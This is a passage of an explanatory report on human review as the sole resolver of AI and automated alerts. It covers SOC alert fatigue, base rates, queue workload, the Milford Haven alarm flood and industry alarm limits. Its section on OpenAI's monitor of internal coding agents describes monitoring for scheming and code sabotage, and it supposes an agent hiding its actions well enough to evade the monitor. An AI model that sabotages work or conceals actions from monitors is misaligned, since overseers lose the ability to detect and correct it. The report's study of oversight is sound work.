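# Human Review as the Only Final Step for AI Alerts: Oversight, Workload and Alert Fatigue

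## What it means for a person to be the last step after an AI alert

Organisations that run computer networks, chemical plants or AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) cannot have staff watch everything, so they leave most of the monitoring to automated detectors. A detector compares activity with a fixed rule or a learned pattern. If it finds a match or a deviation, it sends an alert, which is a message that an event may need action. In process plants, alerts are called alarms.

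In many of these organisations the detector, now often an AI system, can raise alerts, but only a person can dismiss or act on them. That person is the sole human resolver. The rule is popular because it looks like a safeguard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final protection against AI risks, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight fails easily because overseers miss wrong outputs, or notice them and intervene badly.

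### From event to consequence

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, an American retailer, and installed malware to steal customers' credit card data. Months earlier Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detector from the security company FireEye. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts what happened next. The detector found the malware and alerted Target's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore, the team that monitored the company's computer systems and investigated security alerts. The Bangalore team passed the alert to a second centre in Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

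The stages are the same in most SOCs. An event happens (here, someone installs malware), a detector flags it, and the alert joins a queue. A reviewer, the person who decides what an alert means and what happens to it, takes it from the queue and chooses a disposition, which is to dismiss it, escalate it to someone else or act on it. The consequence follows from the disposition, or from the lack of one. The staff in Bangalore escalated the alert, but the staff in Minneapolis did nothing, which had the same effect as dismissing it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis staff may have distrusted the new tool, though that is conjecture.

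*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors on the network and on individual computers that send alerts to a central system, which links related ones. Junior analysts, known as Tier 1, do the initial sorting, or triage. Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 does forensic work and searches for attacks that no detector has flagged. Some SOCs also run a filter that suppresses probable false alerts before anyone sees them.

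In a process plant, the event is physical, such as rising pressure, and the reviewer is the control-room operator. In software work with AI agents, the event may be an action an agent is about to take, and the alert can pause the agent until someone decides whether to allow it.

### Four ways to divide the decision

Phrases such as "human in the loop" leave it largely unclear who resolves an alert. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which is whether the process would still produce its output if the person contributed nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would and the person can only stop or change the output. Requiring approval makes the person a gate, while allowing a short time for a veto before the machine proceeds makes the person a switch, even though older scales of automation place the two arrangements at adjacent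 levels.

In a flag-only arrangement, the AI raises the alert and a person does everything else. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale from Level 0 (manual work) to Level 4 (full autonomy), and the flag-only arrangement is close to the bottom. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs, connect events by hand, and block addresses or isolate computers one at a time.

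A recommending AI adds a verdict or a proposed response to an alert. At Level 1, a model scores alerts by severity, and analysts examine the high-scoring ones and approve steps such as quarantining a file. At Level 2, the software prepares the whole response to detected malware but waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. This implies that it isolates ordinary machines without waiting, so a single SOC can require human approval for its critical servers but not for its laptops. An AI can also give milder help by explaining an alert without giving a verdict. *REFINE* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that analysts use large language models (LLMs) mainly in this way.

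An auto-closing AI dismisses some alerts itself and sends the rest to people. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives a worked example, an alert about seven successful logins to one account from one internal address. One LLM agent claimed there were signs of compromise, a second checked the collected evidence and found none, and a third closed the alert as a false positive with a stated confidence of 0.90. If that closure had been wrong, the alert would not have been in any reviewer's queue. The rules were deliberately asymmetric, requiring concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert but a login history complete enough to justify dismissing it.

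An act-first AI responds before any review. At Mohsin and colleagues' Level 3, the software deletes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected computers, and analysts check its work periodically or when it signals uncertainty. The heading of that level confusingly includes "Human-in-the-Loop", although the analysts only supervise.

A person is the sole resolver of alerts when the AI only flags them or recommends what to do. If the AI can close alerts itself, the person is the sole resolver only of those it escalates. If the AI acts first, the person is not the sole resolver of any alert. A filter ahead of the queue in effect dismisses the alerts it suppresses, so a SOC that runs one has human-only resolution just for the alerts that get through.

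Requiring human approval delays the defender's response, but the attack can continue in the meantime. Because automatic deletion was off, the malware at Target stayed in place for as long as nobody acted.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 events, of which 20 are truly harmful. These counts are invented for illustration.

| | Alert raised | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
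| Harmful events | 18 hits | 2 misses | 20 |
| Harmless events | 49 false alarms | 931 correctly left alone | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of harmful events that the detector catches, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, 18 of 67, or about 27%. So a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% can produce a queue in which 73% of the alerts are false. Some studies call that 73% the "false positive rate", and a reader who confuses it with the false alarm rate will think the detector flags 73% of harmless events instead of 5%.

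A reviewer at the end of this pipeline can remove false alarms but cannot recover the two misses, which never became alerts. The reviewer may also dismiss some of the 18 hits by mistake, which would add to the misses. Catching attacks that raise no alert is a separate task that requires people to search the network themselves. Of the 20 SOC practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, 14 agreed that human analysts can find anomalies that automated systems miss.

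Security analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues also distinguished between two kinds of false alarm. Strict false alarms had no real security event behind them. Benign triggers were correct matches with a legitimate explanation, such as a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Both belong among the 49 in the table, since neither indicates a harmful event, but a better detector rule may not prevent the Java alert, and someone has to know why the old version is there to recognise the alert as benign.

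### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all after seeing many that were mostly false or unimportant. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it partly by how much analysts' accuracy falls over a shift and by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Fatigued reviewers usually lean towards dismissing alerts, so after forty harmless ones they only glance at the forty-first.

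Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence. A reviewer with this habit escalates when the AI recommends escalation, closes the alert when it recommends closure, and looks at nothing when no alert arrives. Mohsin and colleagues treat over-reliance on AI and overload as separate threats to an analyst's grasp of the situation.

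Alert fatigue and automation bias are hard to tell apart from results alone. If the AI recommends dismissing a true alert and the reviewer dismisses it, either could be the cause. Their effects differ when the AI recommends escalation, because fatigue still pushes the reviewer towards dismissal while automation bias pushes them towards escalation. Fatigue can also lead to automation bias. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on a tool's severity scores among the ways analysts cope with a stream of mostly worthless alerts, so a tired reviewer may start to defer to the AI just to get through the queue.

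### Safeguard or transfer of work

Supporters of human-only resolution claim that it keeps control, context and responsibility with people. Context is their strongest argument. The right answer to the Java alert depends on a decision somebody in the organisation once made, and software cannot work it out without access to that decision. Control matters because a wrong automatic response does damage of its own, and Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. In their survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems cannot do detection and preliminary analysis without a human. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' contacts, the respondents were judging whether their own work is necessary, and the survey predates the current generation of LLM agents. On responsibility, *Don't blame me* (2026) sets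 out the usual view that an agent answers for an outcome only if the agent's actions caused it and the agent understood the situation well enough. A person who resolves every alert is at least part of what causes the outcome.

The rival claim is that the rule turns the detector's errors into work for reviewers. In the table, the detector's 49 mistakes become 49 tasks for somebody. Vendors have reason to let this happen because, as Alahmadi and colleagues note, they compete on their ability to detect threats and so concentrate on reducing misses. A lower threshold for raising alerts reduces misses but adds false alarms, which the customer's staff then spend time reviewing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software work, where the burden of review grows directly with the number of actions an AI agent takes if every action gets the same depth of human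 review.

On this view, responsibility moves with the work. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues go further and argue that the phrase "human in the loop" mostly serves to reassure. They draw on a 2022 article by Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. Their argument concerns language and policy and includes no new measurements, but *Don't blame me* offers some experimental support. Its participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

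Both claims can be true of one SOC, perhaps on the same day, if analysts review alerts carefully when it is quiet and click through them mechanically when it is busy. The difference is whether the disposition depends on the evidence. Baum and Laux describe a person who must approve every decision and does so without judgement. That person is a gate in the full causal sense, but Baum and Laux do not consider them an overseer.

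### Tests of real oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as the ability to act autonomously and stay focused on the task. Applied to a queue of alerts, the four conditions become five tests, some of which concern the organisation more than the reviewer.

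Time is the easiest to check. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, asks that every alarm in a plant have a defined response and that operators have enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. By definition, operators don't have enough time during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them (often defined as more than ten in ten minutes). The lack of time can be less obvious in a SOC. Some SOCs judge their analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick reviews and also works against fitting intentions.

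Besides the alert, the reviewer needs the logs behind it, the state of the system and the local facts that explain a benign trigger. The reviewer must also be able to tell true alerts from false ones, because a person can have all the records and still judge no better than chance. Gaube and colleagues treat successful error detection as dependent on both the overseer's skill and how detectable the errors are, so a reviewer who misjudges an alert is not necessarily at fault. Finally, the reviewer must be able to isolate the computer, stop the agent or shut the valve while doing so can still help.

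The last test is whether there is a known outcome for alerts that nobody reaches. Such an alert can stay open, expire after a set time or trigger an automatic response, and whoever designs the system chooses among these, knowingly or not. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) assumes in its simulation that the system acts automatically on every alert the analysts have no capacity to review. Under a strict rule that only humans resolve alerts, the alert can only stay open, because letting it expire would dismiss it without a human decision. An open alert protects nothing while it waits, so an organisation that keeps the strict rule also needs to know how many alerts are waiting and for how long.

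## How many alerts reach the reviewer, and how many are false

### Why rare events make most alerts false

In the example of 1,000 events, the base rate was 2% and about one alert in four was true. Real attacks are usually much rarer than that, and precision falls with the base rate even if the detector gets no worse. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. Harmful events that the detector flags make up b × h of all events, and harmless events that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the two gives the precision:

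precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows what reaches the reviewer at two false alarm rates.

| | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.4% |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alerts | 95 | 95 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| Misses | 5 | 5 |

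A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms here, because 999,900 of the events are harmless. Catching all 100 harmful events at that rate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. At the detector's current hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be true.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this argument to software that looks for attacks on computers. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging a probability. He illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

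Axelsson imagined intrusion detection at a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. At a rate of one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Because Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event, that rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. He thought an officer might manage that number but would stop caring about the alarms, because almost none of them would be real.

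Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this scenario was an assumption and called for measurements to replace it. He also compared his requirement with published tests of detectors from the 1990s. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few of the best came close to meeting it, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, but an article from USENIX, the computing association, finds that many recent research systems are still not designed to minimise the effort an analyst needs to interpret alerts and dismiss false ones.

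### What the threshold trades away

Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold chooses between more misses and more false alarms. The same tradeoff applies to detectors that match fixed patterns, known as signatures, because a broad signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent traffic. A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every setting, from flagging nothing to flagging everything.

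Suppose that lowering the threshold in the example raises the hit rate from 95% to 98% and the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The detector then catches three more harmful events and raises about 3,000 more false alerts, or roughly 1,000 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if one miss could ruin the organisation. But this calculation depends on reviewers reading the four-thousandth alert as carefully as the first, and repeated false alerts tend to make them less careful.

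Adding a human reviewer does not remove the trade-off between false alerts and missed events, because the reviewer sees only what the detector flags and may dismiss some true alerts. If the detector catches 95% of harmful events and the reviewer recognises 90% of the true alerts, together they catch 85.5%. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 95%. Requiring a person to resolve every alert can also make misses more likely. Each false alert then takes staff time, which gives the organisation a reason to raise the alert threshold, and reviewers never see the harmful events that fall below it.

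Missed attacks are hard to find among the events that raised no alert. In the example, 99.9995% of those events are harmless, but this does not prove the detector is good. Harmful events are so rare that the figure would be 99.99% even if the detector never flagged anything. To learn how much a detector misses, an organisation has to test it with known attacks or find real attacks some other way.

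### What analysts report

Alahmadi and colleagues asked the people who read the alerts about the problem. After their survey of 20 practitioners, they interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. Most interviews took place at the workplace and lasted about an hour. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes.

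In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently flag security events that have not happened, and 12 agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Only five agreed that their tools frequently miss real events. These answers are weak evidence that misses are rarer than false alarms, since analysts see false alarms every day but learn of a miss only if something else reveals it.

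Estimates of precision varied widely. One respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, while another said 50 in every 200. The "99%" in the study's title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, and Alahmadi and colleagues did not count alerts themselves. They conclude that most of that 99% were benign triggers, like the Java alert. They base this on testimony too, chiefly from an incident responder who said that benign triggers were very common in his experience.

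The distinction may explain a disagreement between studies. Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem, contrary to what most researchers believed. Analysts who do not blame the tool for a benign trigger may not count it when asked about false positives, even though it still takes up their time.

Some alerts are hard to put in either class. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to enter such commands through web forms. Every sale set off the alert for that kind of attack, and the SOC could not switch the rule off without missing real attempts. In another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, even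 though the networking team sat next to them.

People also add to the false alerts that reach a reviewer. Interviewees at firms that monitor other companies' networks described pressure to pass every suspicious alert on to the customer, because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. The customer's staff then receive alerts that someone has already reviewed but had good reason not to filter out.

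### What 115 million alerts contained

Interviews cannot establish how many alerts are false. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted them at one SOC, which protects a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The SOC had nine members, and its network had more than 17,000 users. They collected 115.6 million alerts from the network monitor between 2018 and 2022, along with reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Only 11 of those attacks happened during the period covered by the alert data, so all the study's findings about how alerts relate to attacks are based on those 11.

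The monitor raised about 135,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then the SOC had refined its rules and installed a system that automatically blocked the sources of some alerts. That system handled 45% of the alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for the staff. The researchers worked with SOC analysts to sort the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

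| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

This monitor's precision depends heavily on what counts as a true alert. If only successful attacks count, about one alert in 13,000 was true. If failed attempts also count, at least 27% were true. If every alert that correctly matched the monitor's rule counts, including benign triggers, the figure is at least 76%. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a reviewer's workload, because the software had already blocked every failed attempt the researchers counted. Excluding all blocked alerts raises that figure only to about one in 7,000.

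Even that figure depends heavily on one attack, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder used a database account with no password to enter a server, without setting off an alert. Two minutes later the intruder set off the first alert by using the server to scan 250 outside machines, and then many more by trying passwords on others. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. An intruder who acted less conspicuously after breaking in might have set off no alert at all. By contrast, when someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the monitor raised one relevant alert among that day's 24,921.

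The benign triggers came largely from a few sources. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, mostly in early 2022 while they were checking for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package. Another 2.6 million recorded failures in the logging system, which software could have recognised by type. So for a large part of the queue, somebody could have written down the exceptions once instead of judging each alert separately.

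Writing them down was laborious because much of the knowledge existed only in people's heads. In the data, 384 internal addresses had set off scanning alerts, and some were legitimate scanners that other departments ran without telling the SOC. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC's staff had set up to test the automatic blocking and had never documented. This supports the case for human context, but also shows that a reviewer may lack that context unless the organisation records it.

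Yang and colleagues also found that network alerts failed to reveal four of the 11 attacks. All four began with a compromised user account. In two cases, the account's owner or another user noticed, and the other two came to light through other channels, such as a mailing list for network administrators. One of the four involved mining cryptocurrency, and the SOC then added a rule for that behaviour, which later caught the Bitcoin miner. People recovered from these misses by reporting what they saw and improving the detector, not by reviewing the alert queue. Eleven attacks are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and the figure covers only the network monitor, because the researchers did not have alerts from the SOC's other tools. Some of the unknown alerts may also belong to attacks that nobody has discovered.

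The study covers one SOC with an unusual network. Outside researchers may connect to parts of it from anywhere in the world, which makes hostile traffic harder to tell from legitimate use. A company behind a strict firewall could see a different mix of alerts. The data don't include a count of harmless events that raised no alert, so they can't be used to calculate the false alarm rate for Bayes' rule.

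### Why published alert volumes are hard to compare

Marketing material often gives a single number for the workload of a typical SOC. *An Alert Has Fired. Now What?*, published by the network monitoring vendor Corelight, puts the average at around 10,000 alerts a day. A company that sells tools to reduce alerts benefits when the number looks large, though that alone does not make the number wrong. The bigger problem is that such a figure means little without a definition of what counts as one alert.

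The number of alerts depends heavily on what counts as one alert. In the Illinois data, when one attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitor could record a single summary alert. When the researchers expanded these summaries into one alert for each target, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million. Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the language of SOCs, where practitioners may distinguish the raw output of single tools from the combined warnings that a central system builds from it. A SOC that counts raw output will report a far larger number than one that counts the warnings its analysts open.

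An average also hides large differences between SOCs. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while others reported more than 100,000. These were estimates from memory, but the range is so wide that a figure of 10,000 may describe few SOCs.

In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues cite an opinion survey of 2,303 security staff, which they take from a 2021 report by the research firm Forrester. In the survey, 51% felt that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their team. This is useful evidence of strain, but it does not show how many alerts those teams received or how many were false, and a team may feel overwhelmed because it has too few people.

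### A monitor that raises few alerts

A system that monitors AI coding agents has produced a very different volume of alerts. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that OpenAI uses to examine its own staff's coding agents. The monitor reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and tool use, normally within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people.

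Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of agent trajectories, which are full records of what an agent did. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day. None from real use reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming. At that rate, a small team could read all of these alerts carefully.

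The count also limits how high the false alarm rate could be at this level of severity. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false and there were only ten million trajectories, the monitor would have wrongly flagged no more than one in 10,000, a tenth of the lower rate in the worked example. Human review of every alert can therefore be manageable, at least when the monitor examines whole sessions and passes on only what it rates as moderately serious or worse.

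IT Brief UK does not report how many of the 1,000 alerts reviewers judged to be true, so their precision cannot be calculated from its article. OpenAI's own staff triggered many of them by deliberately provoking the agents to test them. Like the scans by hired security firms in Illinois, these tests can set off a correct alert without a real incident, so an unknown share of the 1,000 required no response to an actual threat.

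The low count is also poor evidence that the agents rarely misbehave, because a monitor that had a high threshold or was easy to fool would produce few alerts even if misconduct were common. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. It reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not. This check is useful, but it covers only the kinds of misconduct that employees tend to notice, and an agent that hid its actions well enough to escape the staff might also escape the monitor. In a separate test, where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI considers the test easier than real use in several respects. The monitor also did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic. If the same share of sessions was uncovered, that could be up to 10,000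 unexamined sessions in every ten million.

The figures describe review after the fact, when a false alert takes some reading time but interrupts nobody's work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described another monitor, for a model that works on its own for long periods. This monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look, and the user can let the work continue if the alert was false. To test for misses, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, and judged everything the new safeguards missed to be of low severity. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. It says this did not weaken the safeguards, but the post gives no counts of alerts or needless pauses to check this against.

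## What happens when alerts arrive faster than people can resolve them

Whether people can keep up with a queue depends on how fast alerts arrive, how long each takes to resolve and how many reviewers share them. Together these give the workload:

workload = arrival rate × handling time ÷ number of reviewers

The result is the share of the reviewers' time that the alerts need. At 0.5, reviewers are busy half the time. Above 1, the alerts need more time than the reviewers have.

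A hypothetical SOC receives 40 alerts an hour, each takes six minutes to resolve, and five analysts are always on duty. The alerts need 240 minutes of work every hour and the analysts have 300, so the workload is 0.8 of capacity. If a new detection rule raises arrivals to 60 an hour, the alerts need 360 minutes and the workload rises to 1.2. The team can finish only 50 alerts an hour, so the backlog grows by ten every hour.

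| Time since the new rule | Alerts waiting | Wait for the newest alert, oldest first |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 hours | 80 | 1.6 hours |
| 1 day | 240 | 4.8 hours |
| 1 week | 1,680 | 33.6 hours |

The backlog keeps growing for as long as the workload stays above 1, and it takes time to clear afterwards. If the SOC removed the new rule after a day, the analysts would have time for ten backlogged alerts an hour and would need another full day to catch up.

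Waits become long even before the workload reaches 1, because alerts do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty. The average wait before review is then the handling time multiplied by workload ÷ (1 − workload). If alerts take six minutes each to handle, the average wait is 6 minutes at a workload of 0.5, 24 minutes at 0.8 and 114 minutes at 0.95. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same workload, but they also rise steeply near 1.

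Real alerts are less evenly spread than that model assumes, because one event can set off many of them. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, a single intrusion produced 1,101 alerts. A workload that looks manageable as a monthly average can therefore be far above 1 in the hour of an incident.

An overloaded SOC can change any of the three quantities, but its analysts control only the handling time. The arrival rate depends on the detectors and their settings, and the number of analysts depends on the budget. In the example, a sixth analyst would only bring the workload down to 1.0, and a seventh would bring it to 0.86. If the analysts spend four minutes on each alert instead of six, the workload falls back to 0.8 without new staff or changes to the detector, and a manager who counts closed tickets would see this as an improvement.

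In the Illinois case, automatic blocking still left nearly 14,000 alerts a day for a SOC with nine members. If all nine had spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, they would have had less than 20 seconds for each one. They cannot have examined every alert separately. They presumably dealt with many in groups, since one scan can set off hundreds of alerts.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

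The best-known case of alarm overload preceded the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to HSE, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's investigation report records that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes.

That is one alarm every 2.3 seconds. If the two operators shared them evenly, each had 4.7 seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and respond. In that time an operator could press a key to acknowledge the alarm, but could hardly diagnose a fault.

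HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control panel's graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The alarms were therefore one cause among several. A shorter alarm list would not have corrected the valve's false reading, but it might have given the operators time to question it.

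### The limits that industry adopted

Five years after the explosion, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It includes limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, set out the categories from that first edition:

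| Plant condition | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's rating in 1999 |
|---|---:|---|
| Steady running, on average | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 | Definitely excessive |

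EEMUA expected operators to stop using the alarm system if they received more than 100 alarms after an upset. It warned that even fewer than ten could be difficult if several needed a complex response.

Two later standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and IEC 62682, use similar figures. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets as about one alarm per ten minutes in steady running and at most ten in any ten minutes. The targets also call for a plant to spend less than 1% of its time in an alarm flood, which is about seven hours in a 30-day month. A flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes.

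The target for steady running allows ten minutes per alarm, though few alarms need that much work. IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator has to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before being ready for the next alarm. Part of the ten minutes is spent watching a temperature or pressure return to normal. An operator who moves on sooner may not notice that the correction failed.

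The limit for upsets has a different basis. In an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues used video of operators responding to upsets in realistic simulator training to time each kind of behaviour, and estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average. Research on mental workload suggests that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. With that margin, each alarm needs about 61 seconds, so an operator can handle just under ten in ten minutes. This calculation came after EEMUA had published its limit, but gives nearly the same number.

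The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), still treats workload in steady running separately from workload in abnormal conditions, with separate tables for the long-term average alarm rate and for alarms after a major upset. It also describes four states of an alarm system, from overloaded through reactive and stable to robust, and covers automatic load shedding for alarms. The figures above come from the 1999 edition and, through IChemE Safety Centre, from standards and guidance of 2013 and 2016, so readers who need the current EEMUA limits will find them in the 2024 tables.

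These numbers can't simply be applied to a SOC, because they depend on how long a plant alarm takes to handle, and even that varies. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives two examples. A high tank level may need so much diagnosis that an operator can handle only a few such alarms an hour. When a pump stops, the operator can restart it or switch to a spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. A security alert that takes six minutes is closer to the tank alarm. If ten such alerts arrived in ten minutes, a lone analyst would have a workload of 6.

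### How 37 operator consoles measured up

Reising and Montgomery tested whether plants could meet the EEMUA limits. They collected alarm data from 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, most of them in North America. Each console covered the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. The plants belonged to members of the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group that studies how operators handle plant upsets.

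Over a month, the consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third met the target of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter fell between one and two. An earlier HSE survey had found an average of about five.

During upsets, only two of the 37 consoles came close to the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, with peaks between 11 and 20. The other 35 all had periods with 31 to 50 alarms. About two-thirds of the consoles (24) had at least one period with more than 100, the level at which EEMUA expected operators to give up on the alarm system.

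Actual performance was probably worse than these figures suggest. Companies had better data for their better consoles, so those were overrepresented in the sample. The researchers did not record when upsets happened, so the two consoles with the lowest peaks may not have had a serious one during the months measured. However, the monthly averages included start-ups and emergencies as well as steady running, which raised them. The data are more than twenty years old and cannot show how plants perform today.

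When a person must handle every alarm, the gap between the average and peak loads matters more than either figure. More than half of these consoles had a manageable load in an ordinary month, but nearly all exceeded the limit by a wide margin at some point. Alarm floods also tend to come during the upsets in which the operator's judgement matters most.

### The Louisiana State University experiments

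The survey counted alarms but did not measure how well the operators handled them. The Center for Operator Performance, a group of plant operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned experiments from Louisiana State University to find out whether the industry limits were correct. David Strobhar, an engineer active in the centre, and Craig Harvey, a professor at the university, describe two of the experiments in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, published in Chemical Processing.

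In the first study, students of engineering and construction management ran a simulated pipeline for ten-minute periods, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in each. One display listed alarms in order of arrival and coloured them by priority, while another grouped them by priority.

The students responded equally fast at every rate from one to ten alarms. At 20, they were significantly slower, though the grouped display reduced the delay. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, called the drop in performance between ten and 20 "severe". Nobody tested a rate in between, so the students may have begun to struggle at any rate from 11 to 20.

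The experiment had clear weaknesses as a test of real control rooms. The participants were students, ten minutes is a short time, and a third of the alarms were high priority, when only about 5% should be under the industry guidelines.

The second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), addressed all three problems. It tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour simulations. The students had shown no effect up to ten alarms, so this experiment used rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Following the guidelines, 5% of the alarms were high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

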